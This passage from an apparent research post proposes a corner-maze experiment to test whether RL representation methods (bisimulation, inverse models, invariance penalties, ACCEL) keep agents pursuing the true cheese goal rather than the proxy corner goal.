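| CMID | No | Some exceptions to the correlation (5% in the experiments) | No |
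| Bisimulation metrics | No | Reward differences that the proxy can't explain | No |
| Inverse models | No | None for the encoder, but the policy still needs distinguishing levels | No |

Group labels could make rare exceptions more useful. Suppose reaching the wall earns the reward in every level of one group and in 90% of levels in another. An invariance penalty can detect that difference even if the occasional lost reward doesn't change what the agent learns in standard training. If the share is 95% in both groups, the pooled data contain just as many exceptions, but the labels provide no information about the wall. Regret-based training could use the exceptions in either case, but only if it can return to those levels.

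If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, there is no evidence against the proxy for any of these methods to use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that an agent could instead detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

### A direct test

The corner maze would be a good place to start testing representation methods directly, because its proxy is known and its level generator already controls how often the cheese is placed outside the corner. An experimenter could draw the mazes as images with varied backgrounds and train each method with the cheese outside the corner in 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of levels. The methods should include plain PPO, image augmentation, self-prediction, a bisimulation metric, an invariance penalty and a multistep inverse model. Training the same network using ACCEL with exact regret would show how much can be achieved by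 choosing levels differently.

The invariance penalty needs two labelled groups of levels. One group could have the cheese elsewhere in 2% of levels and the other in none, for a pooled share of 1%. Every other method would train on the same pooled levels. A run with shuffled labels would show whether any gain came from the labels or from a side effect of the penalty.

The test levels should vary the background and the cheese's position separately, so that sensitivity to distractors isn't mistaken for pursuing the proxy goal. For each solvable level, the experimenter would record whether the mouse reaches the cheese first, the corner first or neither, and would use invisible cheese to measure how often the mouse reaches it by accident. The main score should exclude mazes where the shortest route to the corner passes the cheese.

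This maze gives a reward only at the end, so a bisimulation encoder might collapse, as both *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn. The mouse might then wander aimlessly and score badly without having adopted any proxy goal. The main comparison should therefore include only agents that reliably solve the ordinary levels, and the experimenter should report how many were excluded.

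A second stage would identify the cause of each failure. The experimenter would freeze the encoder and train a new policy on levels with the cheese in random places. If the new policy quickly learns to find the cheese, the encoder had kept the cheese's position and the old policy had used the wrong feature. If the new policy can't learn the task with the frozen encoder but can with one that receives the true positions, the frozen encoder had probably discarded the cheese's position. An encoder trained with an inverse model could discard it even if the cheese was in a different place in every training level, because the cheese doesn't affect how the mouse moves.

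The most useful score would be the smallest share of distinguishing levels at which agents trained with a method reliably reach the cheese. With 1,000 test levels per agent, the standard error of the success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so differences between training seeds would probably matter more. Twenty seeds would be more informative than five seeds with more test levels.

Runs with no distinguishing levels need to be interpreted differently, because rewarding the cheese and rewarding the corner produce identical training data. A single trained agent can therefore be tested against both goals. If it prefers the cheese, it is right when the goal is the cheese and wrong when the goal is the corner.
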